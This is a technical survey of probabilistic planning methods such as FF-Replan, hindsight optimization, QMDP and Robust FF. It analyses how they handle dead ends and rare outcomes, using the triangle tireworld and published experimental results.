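The score of 28 on the largest map came entirely from a shortage of time to find an optimal plan.

The pessimistic model works because it turns a probable dead end into a certain one. If every move causes a flat, a car that stops where there is no spare can go no further, so any plan that reaches the goal avoids such stops, and the planner doesn't need probabilities to find one. When a tire survives a move, the real state differs from the plan and the agent may have to replan, but it has a good tire and a spare beside the car. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (2017) observes that this model gives the optimal policy on maps of every size, and therefore proposes a brute-force procedure that uses one problem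 from a domain to learn which determinization suits the domain.

The optimistic model's results look like those of a driver who never replans. Pineda and Zilberstein give the probability of a flat as 60% in one place and 40% in another, but the scores fit 40%. At 40%, a car making one, three or five unprotected moves would survive about 30, 11 or 4 times in 50, and the actual counts were 30, 10 and 4.

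None of the simple rules for choosing outcomes handles this domain reliably. Most-likely-outcome determinization keeps the flat if its probability is 51% and drops it at 49%. On problem 3, the car would always arrive in the first case but only about 3% of the time in the second, although the long road is the right choice in both. Logarithmic costs, which solved the climber problem, also fail here. With p = 0.5, each move costs 0.69 whether or not the plan includes a flat. The short road on problem 3 therefore costs 4.2 and the long road 8.3, so the planner chooses the short one. The calculation gives a flat the same cost whether or not there is a spare nearby.

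### Why the worst outcome is not a general rule

Despite the success of the pessimistic model, Pineda and Zilberstein reject always keeping the worst outcome and say that it would perform poorly on the racetrack. Their results support this, at least on the large track, where even the best choice of one outcome for each type of action had a cost 49% higher than the optimal policy's. Keeping the worst outcome is one of those choices, so its cost would be at least that high.

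In other domains, the rule leaves the planner with no plan. In ztravel, for example, the worst outcome of boarding is also the most likely, so the rule fails just as most-likely-outcome determinization did.

A small change to the tireworld causes the same trouble. Suppose the long road in problem 10 has one fewer spare. With p = 0.5, the long road succeeds half the time and the short road about once in 500,000 trips. In the pessimistic model, both roads are certain to reach a dead end, so the planner has no reason to prefer the long one. The rule works only if some route still reaches the goal when every possible accident happens on the same trip.

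### Keeping the flat tire in the model

A planner can also leave both outcomes in the model, but the number of states then grows quickly, because each state has to record which spares the driver has used as well as where the car is. Problem 3 has only 28 locations, but Trevizan and Veloso count 19,562 states, of which the optimal policy can reach 8,190. On problem 60, the optimal solution covers about 10⁷⁰ states.

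The planner SSiPP keeps every outcome of an action but looks only a short way ahead. From the current state, it includes the states reachable by some path with probability at least ρ, along with the immediate results of actions in those states. It treats the states beyond that boundary as temporary goals, each with an estimated remaining cost. When the car reaches one of them, SSiPP plans again from there.

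The researchers compared it with LRTDP, which searches the full model, and UCT, which samples possible futures. The table gives the average number of successes in 50 rounds.

| Planner | Problem 5 | Problem 10 | Problem 20 | Problem 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRTDP | 50.0 | 23.0 | 0.3 | no result |
| UCT, one of three settings | 50.0 | 50.0 | 46.3 | 0.6 |
| SSiPP, ρ = 1 | 50.0 | 27.9 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
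| SSiPP, ρ = 0.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

All the planners began with an estimated cost of zero for every state. With ρ = 1, both results of a move lie on the boundary, because each has a probability of only 0.5, so SSiPP at first treats a stranded car like any other temporary goal. With ρ = 0.5, the search also includes the actions available after the move, and a car with a flat and no spare has none. This is enough lookahead for this domain. Looking further ahead did not always help. With ρ = 0.125, the score on problem 60 was 18.9.

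*ASNets* also reports that LRTDP, with one of two heuristics, succeeded in all 30 trials on problem 5 but in only one on problem 6. LRTDP includes flats in its model, so it probably failed because the problem was too large. A planner that accounts for flats can therefore still fail in the tireworld if planning takes too long.

### Capping the cost of a dead end

A planner that keeps dead ends in its model has to give them a value. If every policy has some chance of reaching a dead end, an infinite penalty makes every policy's expected cost infinite, so the planner cannot rank the policies.

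A common solution, which Pineda and Zilberstein used in their tireworld test, is to cap the cost of every state at a number D:

V(s) = min { D, minₐ [ C(s,a) + Σₛ′ T(s,a,s′) V(s′) ] }

The cap guarantees that heuristic search converges. The planner computes its policy as if the agent could give up in any state at a cost of D.

If D is too low, the planner will choose a dangerous route when a safe one exists. On problem 1 with p = 0.5, the first move on the short road costs 1. Half the time, the car then needs one more move, and otherwise it is stranded at a cost of D. The expected cost is 1.5 + 0.5D, compared with 5.5 for the long road, so the planner takes the short road whenever D is below 8. With D = 7, the short road has an expected cost of 5 and strands the car on half its trips, although the long road never does. The risk can't be seen from the expected cost alone, because a safe trip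 of exactly five actions would also cost 5.

A cap that is high enough for a small map may be too low for a large one. On problem 10, the long, safe road takes 59.5 actions on average. With D = 50, the planner counts this as 50, the same value it gives to a stranded car, so it has no reason to prefer the safe road to a gamble. If the designer chose D only to make the algorithm converge, the planner's choice doesn't reflect anyone's judgment that the risk was worth taking.

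### Maximizing the chance of reaching the goal

Another approach considers the probability of success before it considers cost. *Revisiting Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning* (2016), a conference paper by Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, calls this objective MaxProb. A goal state has value 1, and a dead end has value 0. Every other state takes the value of its best action:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s,a,s′) V(s′)

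On problem 1 with p = 0.5, the short road reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and the long road with probability 1, so a MaxProb planner takes the long road however many moves it needs. Because MaxProb does not penalize pointless detours, some planners then look for the policy with the fewest expected moves among those with the highest probability of success.

A planner that strictly follows this order of priorities would accept 10,000 extra actions to raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.91%. Steinmetz and colleagues also study two weaker objectives. For AtLeastProb, the planner must find a policy whose chance of success meets a chosen threshold, and for ApproxProb, one whose chance of success is within a chosen distance of the maximum. The planner can stop searching early with either objective.

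Loops make MaxProb harder to compute. Suppose the only action in state A leads to state B, and the only action in B leads back to A. Neither state can reach the goal. But if the planner starts by giving both a value of 1, each value is computed from the other, so both stay at 1 and still satisfy the equation. The planner needs an extra step to find and remove such loops. The triangle tireworld has no loops, so this step is unnecessary there.

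Steinmetz and colleagues found that all-outcomes determinization can safely be used to detect dead ends, by applying quick classical-planning estimates to the determinized problem. If the goal is unreachable even when the planner can choose every outcome, it is also unreachable in the real problem. The test is therefore reliable even though it makes the same optimistic assumption that leads FF-Replan into dead ends. However, it doesn't identify states from which the goal is reachable but the planner might still fail. In experiments on 1,089 problems, heuristic search increased the share of problems solved by 9% without this test and by 12% with it.

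### Delay and irreversible loss

Replanning works well when a mistake only wastes time. *POrTAL* (2025) describes a robot looking for a cup that may be on a desk or on a kitchen table along the way. FF-Replan would generally send the robot straight to the desk, and if the cup wasn't there, the robot would have to go back to the table. It would still find the cup, but it would travel further than with a planner that considered both possibilities and had it check the table in passing.

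Roadside help made the same difference in the 2004 tire problems. FF-Replan reached the goal in every trial when the driver could pay for help and so always recover from a flat, but it failed in most trials without that option. Schmalz notes in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that even the best current replanners cannot guarantee that they will reach the goal.

Delay can become irreversible if time or fuel is limited. Steinmetz and colleagues study tasks in which every action uses part of a fixed budget and the goal becomes unreachable once the budget runs out. Suppose each action in problem 1 uses one unit and p = 0.5. The long road takes four units for its moves and one more for each repair, with at most three repairs.

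| Budget | Chance of arriving by the short road | Chance of arriving by the long road |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 7 | 50% | 100% |

With a budget of four, a single repair on the long road makes the goal unreachable, and the short road is better. With a budget of six, the long road is much better, but a planner using the pessimistic determinization finds no plan, because that model includes a flat on every move and the long road then requires seven units.

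## FF-Hindsight and planning with foreknowledge of chance

FF-Replan fails in the tireworld because its deterministic model either leaves out flat tires or lets the planner decide when they happen. Hindsight optimization avoids both faults by drawing the chance events at random, with their true probabilities, before planning starts, so a flat with a 50% chance occurs in about half of the draws. Chong, Givan and Chang introduced the method in 2000 to control communication networks. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) applied it to planning problems with a program called FF-Hindsight.

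FF-Hindsight keeps every outcome at its correct probability but removes the agent's uncertainty about which outcome will occur. In each sampled future, the planner knows in advance everything that will go wrong and plans around it, which a real agent can't do.

### How hindsight optimization works

A sampled future settles every chance event up to a horizon, which is a fixed number of steps ahead. For each state, action and time step, it contains a random number between 0 and 1 that selects the outcome. In the climber problem, for example, a number below 0.6 could mean a safe landing and any other number a fatal fall. Every action then has a certain result, so a classical planner such as FF can solve the problem. The whole procedure has five steps:

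1. Sample a set of futures.
2. Take one of the available actions and find the states it may lead to.
3. From each of those states, solve every sampled future as a deterministic problem.
4. Average the results over the futures and weight the states by their probabilities, which gives a value for the action.
5. Do the same for the other actions, execute the best one, observe the result, and start again with new futures.

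No plan reaches the goal after a fall, so climbing down alone gets a value of 0.6. Calling for help leads to the goal in every future and gets a value of 1, so the planner calls for help.

The method needs a lot of computation. With ten available actions and 20 futures, FF has to solve at least 200 problems before the agent makes a move.

### Why the estimate is too high

Let R(F,π) be the total reward that policy π earns in future F. The true value of a state and its hindsight value differ only in the order of two operations:

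True value: V = max over π of E[ R(F,π) ]

Hindsight value: V′ = E[ max over π of R(F,π) ]

The true value, V, is the expected reward of the single policy that does best on average. The hindsight value, V′, is the average reward when the planner can pick a different plan for each future. The best plan for a given future gets at least as much reward in that future as any fixed policy, and this remains true when rewards are averaged over all futures. V′ is therefore never lower than V, and the difference is the clairvoyance bias.

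Suppose an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0.6 or enter a passage that it can leave only through one of two doors. One door gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent has no way to find out which is which. It has to guess, so entering the passage has an expected reward of 0.5 and the safe action is better.

If each sampled future fixes one winning door, the planner opens that door in every future and values the passage at 1.0. If the planner instead samples each door's success independently with probability 0.5, both doors lose in a quarter of the futures and it values the passage at 0.75. Either way, the planner chooses the passage and loses 0.1 on average. Sampling more futures would not correct this overestimate.

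The estimate can even depend on the order in which the problem file lists outcomes. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues explained in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning* (2010) that FF-Hindsight draws one random number per time step and uses it for all states and actions. They mention that this has a potential pitfall, and the doors illustrate one. If the file lists "pays 1" first for both doors, a number below 0.5 makes both doors win and a higher number makes both lose. If it lists one door's outcomes in the opposite order, exactly one door wins in each future.

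| How the doors' results are related in each future | Hindsight value of the passage | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one door wins | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Each door is drawn independently | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Both win or both lose | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that opens only one door has the same chance of winning in all three cases.

The error comes from choices after the first action. The planner evaluates each first action across all the futures, so it can't tailor that action to each one. Once the agent is at the doors, the planner correctly values each door at 0.5, but the safe action is no longer available.

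Replanning could fail even if the agent were able to walk back. Suppose going back carries a penalty of 0.05 and each future has one winning door. In every future, the planner finds a plan to go back, return to the doors and open the right one, for a total of 0.95. Opening a door now is worth only 0.5, so the agent walks back. At the entrance, the passage again appears to be worth 1.0. The agent could go back and forth until the trial ends.

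### When the method is sure to reach the goal

Yoon and colleagues also investigated conditions under which hindsight optimization is guaranteed to be effective at reaching the goal, and gave examples of how it can go wrong. One such condition follows from independent draws. Suppose the planner draws each outcome separately for every state, action and time step, and values a state by the share of futures in which some plan reaches the goal before the horizon. A state then has a hindsight value of exactly 1 only if some real policy is certain to reach the goal in time.

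To see why, suppose no policy is certain to succeed from the current state. Then every action has at least one outcome after which success is still uncertain. One possible future contains such an outcome for every action at every step, and no plan reaches the goal in that future. It may be extremely unlikely, but its probability is above zero, so the average is below 1.

With exact averages and a fixed deadline, an agent that starts with a guaranteed way to reach the goal will never abandon it for a risky one. The method therefore suits the triangle tireworld, where the long road has a value of 1 and the first move on the short road has a value of at most 0.5 when half of all moves cause a flat tire.

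This guarantee doesn't cover the two-door problem because its best option has a value of only 0.6. If the safe action were worth 1, a planner using independent draws would choose it over the passage, which it would value at 0.75. But with one winning door per future, the planner would value both options at 1 and might pick either.

A planner that samples only a few futures may also miss the unlikely ones in which a route fails, and so be unable to tell a route that is certain to succeed from one that probably will. The 2010 paper cites a bound from the earlier work: the loss stays below ε/2 with probability 1 − δ if the number of futures exceeds (16/ε²) ln(AH/δ), where A is the number of actions and H is the horizon. For ten actions, a horizon of 200, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 17,000 futures, but the researchers used 20 in their experiments.

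### Results against FF-Replan

The 2008 paper reports that FF-Hindsight outperformed several probabilistic planners, including FF-Replan, on many problems. The 2010 experiments allow a closer comparison because Yoon and colleagues ran the planners on the same computer, with 30 minutes for 30 trials of each problem. They tested FF-Hindsight, an improved version called FF-Hindsight+, and the single-outcome variant of FF-Replan. The table gives the number of successful trials on some 2004 competition problems and on four problems by Little and Thiebaux.

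| Problem | FF-Replan, single-outcome | FF-Hindsight | FF-Hindsight+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 11 blocks | 30 | 8 | 30 |
| Boxworld, 10 cities and 10 boxes | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 3 | 28 | 28 |
| Tire problem with dead ends | 7 | 18 | 18 |
| Towers of Hanoise | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| ztravel | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| All 20 problems from 2004 | 414 | 365 | 468 |
| Climber | 19 | 30 | 30 |
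| Tireworld 1 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Tireworld 10 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Tireworld 17 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

FF-Hindsight did much better than FF-Replan on the problems with dead ends. But it had fewer successes across the 2004 problems, mainly because it ran out of time in Blocksworld and Boxworld, where mistakes are easy to correct. Lack of time also lowered its scores in the larger tireworlds.

The 28 successes in Exploding Blocksworld are suspicious. The best plan for the 2004 problem succeeds 49% of the time, so its chance of scoring 28 or more is less than one in a million. The 2010 experiments may have used a different version of the problem or the simulator. The scores of 18 and 17 on the next two problems are close to the highest expected scores that any policy could achieve.

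### Three improvements

To evaluate fewer actions, FF-Hindsight+ first solves the sampled futures from the current state and keeps only the actions that begin at least one of the resulting plans. This removed more than 80% of the available actions in Boxworld and almost 90% in a 2006 domain called Random.

The shortcut can exclude the best action from consideration. Yoon and colleagues describe a state with one safe action, which always reaches the goal in two steps, and N gambles, each of which reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. The safe action begins the shortest successful plan only in futures where all N gambles fail, which have probability (1/2)ᴺ. With ten gambles and 20 sampled futures, there is only about a 2% chance that the planner will consider the safe action. The original FF-Hindsight would evaluate every action, giving the safe one a value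 of 1 and each gamble 0.5. The shortcut therefore introduces clairvoyance bias into the choice of first action, which the original method made without that bias.

The next change reduces planning time when events are predictable. After choosing an action, the planner compares all the plans that begin with it and finds the longest opening sequence of actions they share. The agent follows that sequence without replanning unless one of the actions becomes impossible. Yoon and colleagues tested this on a problem in which a robot carries ten balls between rooms and sometimes fumbles the slippery ones. FF-Hindsight took 14 minutes for 30 successful trials, regardless of how many balls were slippery. FF-Hindsight+ took less than a minute when none were slippery and six minutes when all were.

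Finally, FF-Hindsight+ adds one plan from all-outcomes determinization to the sampled plans, weighting it by its probability to limit the effect of its optimism. This gives the planner some guidance when success requires an unlikely outcome. The researchers credit this addition with raising the score on ztravel from 0 to 30. In Zenotravel, a similar domain from 2006, successes rose from 0 to 310 out of 450.

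Yoon and colleagues say that FF-Hindsight failed on ztravel because ordinary sampling could not find the unlikely outcome. This explanation seems incomplete. Boarding succeeds one time in 20, so a future of 200 steps should contain about ten steps at which boarding would succeed. FF may instead have had trouble finding a plan that delayed boarding until one of those steps.

On the 2006 competition problems, FF-Hindsight+ succeeded in 60% of trials, FF-Hindsight in 40%, and FPG, which ran on a different computer, in about 53%. The comparison leaves out the all-outcomes variant of FF-Replan, which had reached 77% and did better than FF-Hindsight+ in all nine domains except Exploding Blocksworld. These results come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little, but it isn't clear that sampling futures was worth the extra time on most of these problems.

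The 2008 competition put more emphasis on dead ends. FF-Hindsight+ had 1,827 successes on its problems, compared with 1,502 for FF-Hindsight and 1,258 for RFF, the competition's winner. Much of the lead over RFF came from one domain, Search and Rescue, where FF-Hindsight+ had 450 successes and RFF had none.

### Choosing many actions at once

Evaluating actions one at a time becomes impractical when the agent can do several things at once. An administrator who may reboot any five of 40 computers has more than 650,000 combinations to choose from. *Hindsight Optimization for Probabilistic Planning with Factored Actions* (Issakkimuthu, Fern and colleagues, 2015) avoids listing them by turning the whole calculation into one integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers.

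The program contains a separate copy of every state and action variable for each future and time step. Sampled random numbers fix the outcomes, and the program maximizes the average reward over the futures. One constraint requires the first action to be the same in every future, but later actions may differ. An optimal solution therefore selects the same first action as ordinary hindsight optimization and has the same bias.

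The researchers compared this method with PROST, using five futures and up to 180 seconds per decision. Higher rewards are better.

| Problem | Integer program | PROST |
|---|---|---|
| Sysadmin 10 | 1,510.2 | 1,272.1 |
| Game of Life 10 | 723.6 | 578.9 |
| Traffic 10 | −93.9 | −115.5 |
| Elevators 8 | −77.6 | −74.1 |

The advantage was greatest on large problems with many combinations of actions, but it depended on having enough time to solve the program. With one second per decision, the solver never found a provably optimal solution on Traffic 10, and the reward fell to −341.8, compared with −106.4 for PROST.

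The method failed in Navigation, where a robot can take a long, safe path or one of several shorter paths on which it may be destroyed. Once it enters a risky area, it can't return to the safe one. In many futures at least one risky path happens to be safe, and the planner has the outcomes in advance, so it can always pick a safe one. Suppose there are five such paths, each independently safe with probability 0.4. At least one is safe in 92% of futures, but a robot that must commit to one survives only 40% of the time. On the problem that Issakkimuthu and colleagues examined in detail, the reward stayed close to the minimum of −40 whether they used one future or ten. PROST did significantly better.

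### Strategy fusion in card games

Programs for bridge and similar games make the same mistake about hidden cards. A common method deals the unseen cards at random many times, solves each deal as if all the cards were face up, and plays the card with the best average result. Frank and Basin (1998), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, called this error "strategy fusion". The program combines the best strategies for different deals, although a player who can't tell the deals apart has to use the same strategy for all of them.

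A bridge player who is missing a queen, for example, may have to guess which opponent holds it. With the cards face up, there is nothing to guess. As in the example of the two doors, the program therefore counts on winning the trick and may reject another line of play that works 60% of the time.

Such programs can still play very well. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) investigated why in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, using artificial games whose properties they varied. Two of these properties affect how much harm strategy fusion does. It does less harm when neighboring final positions usually have the same result, because a wrong last-minute guess then makes little difference. It also does less harm when play quickly reveals hidden information, as in card games where every trick reveals several cards. The two-door problem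 meets neither condition, since the doors have opposite results and the agent learns nothing before it chooses.

### QMDP and the value of information

QMDP is a method for agents that can't observe the state directly and have only a belief state, a probability distribution over the states the world may be in. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced it in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995). It first solves the problem as if the state were always visible, which gives a value Q(s,a) for each action in each state. It then averages these values using the belief state b:

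Q(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s,a)

The calculation assumes that the agent will know the true state from the next step onward. Suppose a sign at the entrance to the passage shows which door wins, and reading it reduces the reward by 0.1. The best plan is to read the sign and then open the right door, which is worth 0.9. QMDP also values this plan at 0.9, but it values entering without reading at 1.0 because it assumes that the agent will know the winning door anyway. So the agent ignores the sign and gets 0.5 on average.

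QMDP gives no credit for what an action reveals. Researchers often say, less precisely, that it never gives up reward to gain information, but it can still choose an action that does so. If the sign stood next to the doors, QMDP would read it, because it values reading at 0.9 and opening a door immediately at 0.5. If the agent could also wait without penalty, QMDP would value waiting at 1.0 and choose that instead. Waiting reveals nothing, so the agent would wait at every step.

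Foreknowledge does less harm when the agent gathers information through its ordinary work. Kiesel and Ruml (2014), in *Planning Under Temporal Uncertainty Using Hindsight Optimization*, simulated an office robot that had to deliver an object that could be in any of up to five locations. In each sampled world, the planner knew where the object was. During execution, when the robot found nothing at a location, it removed that location from its list and planned again. It delivered the object in every trial, and took fewer actions with five or ten samples per decision than with one.

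The same planner also had to hand an object to a person who would arrive at an uncertain time and stay only briefly. Ten samples were enough in all but the hardest version, where the planner never made the delivery. Kiesel and Ruml call hindsight optimization unsound because even unlimited samples do not guarantee the best action. They contrast it with UCT, which has that guarantee, and cite a 2010 comparison on the Canadian Traveler's Problem in which UCT did better with many samples but hindsight optimization performed well with a moderate number.

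### The anticipatory gap

Mercier and Van Hentenryck (2007), in *Performance Analysis of Online Anticipatory Algorithms for Large Multistage Stochastic Integer Programs*, provide a way to measure how much foreknowledge matters in a given problem. Let O(s,x,F) be the reward of an agent that makes decision x in state s and then acts with full knowledge of future F. The anticipatory gap of the state is:

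g(s) = E[ maxₓ O(s,x,F) ] − maxₓ E[ O(s,x,F) ]

The first term allows a different decision in each future, while the second requires one decision for all of them. If the same decision is best in every future, the gap is zero.

Mercier and Van Hentenryck bound the total loss by adding up the gaps along each possible course of events, using the decisions that make the sum largest. The average of this sum is the global anticipatory gap. They prove that the method's expected loss, compared with an agent that knows the future throughout, is at most the global gap plus a sampling error. The sampling error shrinks exponentially as the number of futures grows, but the global gap does not, because it is a property of the problem.

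In the two-door problem with one winning door per future, the gap at the entrance is zero because entering the passage is best in every future. At the doors, full knowledge is worth 1 and a guess is worth 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. The global gap is also 0.5, which equals the hindsight planner's loss compared with a clairvoyant agent. The planner loses only 0.1 compared with the best real policy, which earns 0.6. A planner that checked only the gap at the entrance would not detect either loss.

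The gap can be small even in a problem with a lot of chance. Mercier and Van Hentenryck analyze a router that sends one data packet per time step. Packets are worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 and expire if not sent within two steps. The router's only difficult choice is between an old packet that is about to expire and a more valuable new one that could wait. Sending the old packet is a mistake only if one worth more than it arrives next. For one set of arrival rates, they calculate that the global gap is less than 5.55% of what a clairvoyant router would earn.

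For more complicated problems, they suggest counting how often the chosen decision is also the best one in the sampled futures. On average, the two agreed about 80% of the time in a reservation system with six possible decisions and about 90% of the time in packet scheduling. They caution that this measure is useless when some states carry very high penalties, as is often the case in problems with dead ends, because a few disagreements can then greatly worsen the result.

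### Correcting the bias

One way to remove the bias is to require the planner to make the same decision in all futures that the agent can't yet tell apart. At the two doors, the planner would have to open the same door in every future, and the value of the passage would fall to 0.5. *An anytime multistep anticipatory algorithm for online stochastic combinatorial optimization* (2011) describes the one-step method as a simplification that omits such constraints on later decisions.

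With the constraints added, the planner can no longer solve each future separately. Issakkimuthu and colleagues note that a related method, sample average approximation, converges to the best policy under some conditions but needs more computation. According to work that Mercier and Van Hentenryck cite, the number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the number of decision stages. The number that hindsight optimization needs grows only logarithmically.

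In *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) plan for each future separately and subtract a penalty for using foreknowledge. The penalty must average zero for any policy that does not depend on knowing the future. In the doors example, the penalty can be the door's actual reward minus 0.5. The planner then gets 1 − 0.5 from the winning door and 0 + 0.5 from the losing door. Both equal 0.5, so it gains nothing from knowing which door wins. This penalty uses each door's true expected reward, which in a larger problem is what the planner is trying to calculate. An approximate penalty usually removes only part of the bias.

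## Robust FF and plans that cover likely deviations

FF-Replan replans only when an outcome takes the agent off its plan. A more cautious planner can plan responses to the likeliest deviations in advance and leave only the rest to replanning. The agent then has to pause to replan less often, but the planner must choose which deviations to cover. Most planners of this kind choose by probability, although a rare deviation may be the most harmful one.

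### Envelopes and the OUT state

Dean, Kaelbling, Kirman and Nicholson published an early method of this kind in 1995. Their planner works on an envelope, a small set of states for which it has actions, and merges all other states into a single state called OUT. In this smaller model, an action leads to OUT with the probability that it would take the agent outside the envelope. OUT has an estimated cost for whatever the agent would need to do from there. The planner solves this small MDP, extends the envelope where the agent is likely to leave it, and repeats until time runs out.

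Planning for likely deviations is promising because an agent that follows a good policy visits little of the state space. In *Short-Sighted Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Trevizan and Veloso give figures for six simulated racetracks with 4,776 to 300,460 states. The optimal policy could reach at most 14% of the states on any track, and less than 1% on one.

The planner's choices depend heavily on the estimated cost of OUT. Suppose a shortcut costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.9, but otherwise takes the agent out of the envelope. A longer road inside the envelope costs 3 and always reaches the goal. If OUT costs K, the shortcut's expected cost is 1 + 0.1K, so the planner takes it whenever K is below 20. But the planner assigns the same K to every exit, whether it leads to a two-minute detour or over a cliff, until it adds the states beyond those exits to the envelope.

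The planner may never add the cliff to its envelope. As Trevizan and Veloso describe the method, the planner also removes unlikely states after each extension, since the envelope would otherwise grow until it contained the whole problem. They consider this removal the method's main drawback, because the planner may need those states to avoid a dead end or a large cost.

### How Robust FF builds a policy

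Robust FF (RFF), which won the 2008 competition, builds its envelope out of classical plans. Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter, in *RFF*, describe the procedure:

1. Determinize the problem, run FF from the start state, and store each state on the plan with its action.
2. List the states that the real outcomes of those actions could produce and that have no action yet.
3. Simulate the policy many times with the true probabilities, and count the share of runs that reach one of these uncovered states.
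4. Stop if that share is no higher than a chosen threshold ρ.
5. Otherwise, run FF from every uncovered state, add the new plans to the policy, and go back to the second step.

Suppose the first plan has four steps, each of which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise puts the agent in an uncovered state. The agent leaves the plan with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. In the next round, FF finds a one-step recovery from each of the four uncovered states. Each recovery works with probability 0.9 and takes the agent where the failed step should have. The agent now leaves the policy only if a step and its recovery both fail, which has a probability of 1% per step and about 3.9% for the whole trip. With a threshold of 5%, RFF stops here. Another round of the same kind would reduce the probability to 0.4%.

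The paper's introduction describes an all-outcomes model, but in the algorithm section RFF keeps only the most probable outcome of each action, on the grounds that plans built on likely outcomes are less likely to fail. This determinization does less harm in RFF than in FF-Replan, because RFF then uses the full model to find the states each action might lead to.

From each uncovered state, FF only needs to reach some state that already has an action, rather than plan all the way to the goal. Classical planners slow down when they have many possible goals, so RFF gives FF only some of the covered states as goals. One variant picks these states at random, and another uses simulation to find ones that the agent is likely to reach.

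If a goal is reachable from every state, the procedure must eventually stop. Each round gives an action to at least one state that had none, and there are finitely many states, so either the share falls to the threshold or no uncovered state remains. This argument assumes that FF always finds a plan, but the most-likely-outcome model may not contain one. Schmalz (2021), in *Replanning with Guarantees for Planning under Uncertainty*, implemented a version of RFF that switches to all-outcomes determinization when FF finds no plan. The all-outcomes model has a plan whenever the goal is reachable.

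If RFF calculated the probabilities exactly, the probability of having to replan while executing the finished policy would be at most ρ. Exact calculation takes too long on large problems, so RFF estimates the probabilities by simulation, and the bound holds only approximately. Suppose ρ is 5% and a policy leaves its envelope 8% of the time. With 100 simulated runs, the estimate will be 5% or less about 18% of the time, and RFF will stop too early. With 1,000 runs this almost never happens. RFF also repeats the test after every round and stops at the first pass, so a policy may get several chances to pass by luck.

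### What the threshold measures

RFF's bound is on the probability of having to replan. Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues use "failure" to mean having to replan, not missing the goal, and they state that RFF does not handle dead ends.

The policy that leaves its envelope about 4% of the time passes a 5% threshold wherever its exits lead. If every exit leads to a detour of two extra actions, the average trip is about 0.08 actions longer, but if every exit leads to a dead end, about 40 robots in a thousand never arrive. A policy that leaves its envelope 6% of the time, always into the two-action detour, fails the threshold even though it is better than the one that loses 40 robots.

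More rounds would not make the dangerous policy safe. RFF adds actions for states that have none, but it does not change the earlier action that created the danger. In the triangle tireworld, it would therefore stay on the short road, because the long road requires a different first move.

The test can also pass a policy that never reaches the goal. Each simulated run ends at a goal, at an uncovered state or after a maximum number of steps, and only ending at an uncovered state counts as a failure. A policy that cycles among covered states until the step limit therefore passes.

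A policy can cover every state and be certain to reach the goal but still be a bad one. Schmalz gives an example with two ways to reach the goal. One is a single action that costs 100. The other starts with an action that costs 1. After that action, the agent has a 0.75 probability of being able to reach the goal for a further 10, and a 0.25 probability of landing in a state from which reaching the goal costs 1,000. RFF's first plan is based on the good outcome, so the second route appears to cost only 11. The true expected cost of that route is 1 + 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1,000, or 258.5.

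RFF does slightly worse still. From the bad state, it searches for the lowest-cost path back to any covered state and finds one with a cost of 999. Reaching the goal from there adds another 10, for a total of 1,009 instead of 1,000. The expected cost rises to 260.75, and the agent will never need to replan.

### Rare outcomes in simulation

A designer worried about rare disasters might set the threshold to zero, requiring that no simulated run leave the policy. This helps more with more runs, because an outcome that occurs with probability q per run has a (1 − q)ᴺ chance of never appearing in N independent runs.

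| Simulated runs | Outcome with probability 0.01 | Outcome with probability 0.001 | Outcome with probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

An outcome with probability 0.001 per run has about a 90% chance of never occurring in 100 simulated runs, but a robot that makes 1,000 real trips has a 63% chance of meeting it at least once. As a rule of thumb, if N runs produce no failures, the true failure probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so 100 clean runs only rule out failure probabilities above roughly 3%.

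The 2008 version of RFF has some protection against overlooking rare outcomes, because it takes its list of uncovered states from the model and plans from all of them in each round, however unlikely they are. It can still leave a rare outcome without a plan if its simulations miss that outcome and it stops before the next round. A planner that records only the uncovered states its simulations visit is more likely to overlook rare outcomes, because it can't plan for an outcome it has never sampled.

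Schmalz ran RFF until 5,000 simulations in a row stayed inside the policy. On one Exploding Blocksworld problem, RFF met this condition while its policy still left some states uncovered, and the policy improved later when the agent reached them. Bad luck in sampling is unlikely to be the cause, because every explosion in these tests had probability 0.5. Even an uncovered state that required ten explosions would occur about once in 1,000 runs, so the chance of missing it in 5,000 runs would be less than 1%. The program also limited the length of its simulations, which may have contributed.

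### Robust FF against other planners

The 2008 win shows that preparing for likely deviations worked well on many of the competition's problems, though not in Search and Rescue.

Trevizan and Veloso later compared RFF with their own planner, SSiPP, on 60 problems from that competition, allowing 20 minutes for 50 rounds of each problem. The best of twelve SSiPP settings did at least as well as RFF on 44 problems. When they chose the best setting for each type of problem, the figure rose to 52. Both figures are somewhat biased toward SSiPP because the researchers picked the settings after seeing the results.

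In Schmalz's tests, RFF and FF-Replan produced nearly optimal policies for ordinary Blocksworld almost immediately. In the tireworld, RFF again stopped within the first measurement because its simulations had reached no uncovered state, but its policies had a very small probability of reaching the goal. These tests gave every state a "give up" action with a fixed penalty, so states with a stranded car presumably counted as covered.

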